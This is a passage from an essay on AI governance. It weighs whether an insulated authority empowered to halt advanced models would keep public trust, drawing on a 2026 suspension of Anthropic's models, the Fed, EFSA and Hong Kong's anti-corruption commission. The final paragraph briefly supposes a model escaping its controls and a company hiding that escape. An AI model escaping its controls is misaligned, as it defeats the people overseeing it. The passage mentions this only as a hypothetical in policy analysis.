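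In June 2026 Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The Trump administration had banned the company from the Pentagon in February. Whatever the reasons for the suspension, a suspicious observer could see it as another move against a company out of favour, and the government had no independent body that might have persuaded such an observer otherwise. Given that experience, Anthropic's later proposal to require a judge's approval for any halt makes sense, though it would also make halts rarer.

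An authority could reduce the damage to its reputation by publishing as much of its testing as safety allows and letting foreign institutes repeat the tests, since endorsement by other agencies slightly raised EFSA's standing. It could set conditions on the first day for lifting the halt, so that the company knows what to fix and the public can see progress. It could also allow some uses to continue, such as the blind user's reading aid. These steps would give people something to judge besides the absence of a disaster, though they would probably not satisfy someone whose business failed in the third month.

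### The case for an insulated authority

Many people distrust both politicians and AI companies, which is the best reason to expect an insulated authority to fare better than the scenario suggests. Someone who thinks the president would favour his donors and the company would hide the danger may accept a halt from a body that answers to neither, even if it annoys her. In the autumn of 2025, more Americans trusted the Fed than the president to handle the economy, even though the Fed had presided over several years of high prices.

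The strongest precedent is Hong Kong's anti-corruption commission, which seems to have benefited from public distrust of the government. An AGI authority would also start out amid public distrust, both of the industry and of its political allies.

The argument also applies especially well to halts, because people are most likely to question the motive for a halt. If a cabinet secretary shuts down a company's model, her opponents will look at who gave money to the president's campaign. An insulated official has fewer ties to campaign donors. The EFSA experiment found almost no benefit from independence, but its participants had no reason to suspect that the Slovak or Finnish parliament wanted to help a company.

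Two things weaken this case. The comparison between the Fed and the president only shows which institution people prefer, and they can prefer the authority while trusting it less each year. Distrustful people may also refuse to believe that the authority is independent. When an independent commission proposed higher pay for politicians, Danes thought that politicians had influenced it. Users of a halted model could likewise decide that a rival company had arranged the halt.

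The public would have some reason to suspect industry influence. Few people outside the leading companies have worked on the most advanced models, so the authority would have to hire from those companies, and its staff might hope to return. Laws against dismissal would not address this. Long bans on taking industry jobs afterwards would help, but they would leave the authority with fewer candidates to choose from.

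The commission in Hong Kong also earned its support by pursuing powerful people. It caught specific officials of a kind the public already suspected. An AGI authority that halts a model because of a forecast has no culprit to name. If it stopped a model because the company had hidden the model's escape from its controls, the case would be much closer to Hong Kong's, and people who distrust AI companies would have a reason to support the authority. Insulation therefore seems likely to help an AGI authority most when it punishes misconduct and least when it prevents an accident that nobody else can foresee, but the authority cannot choose which kind of case comes first.
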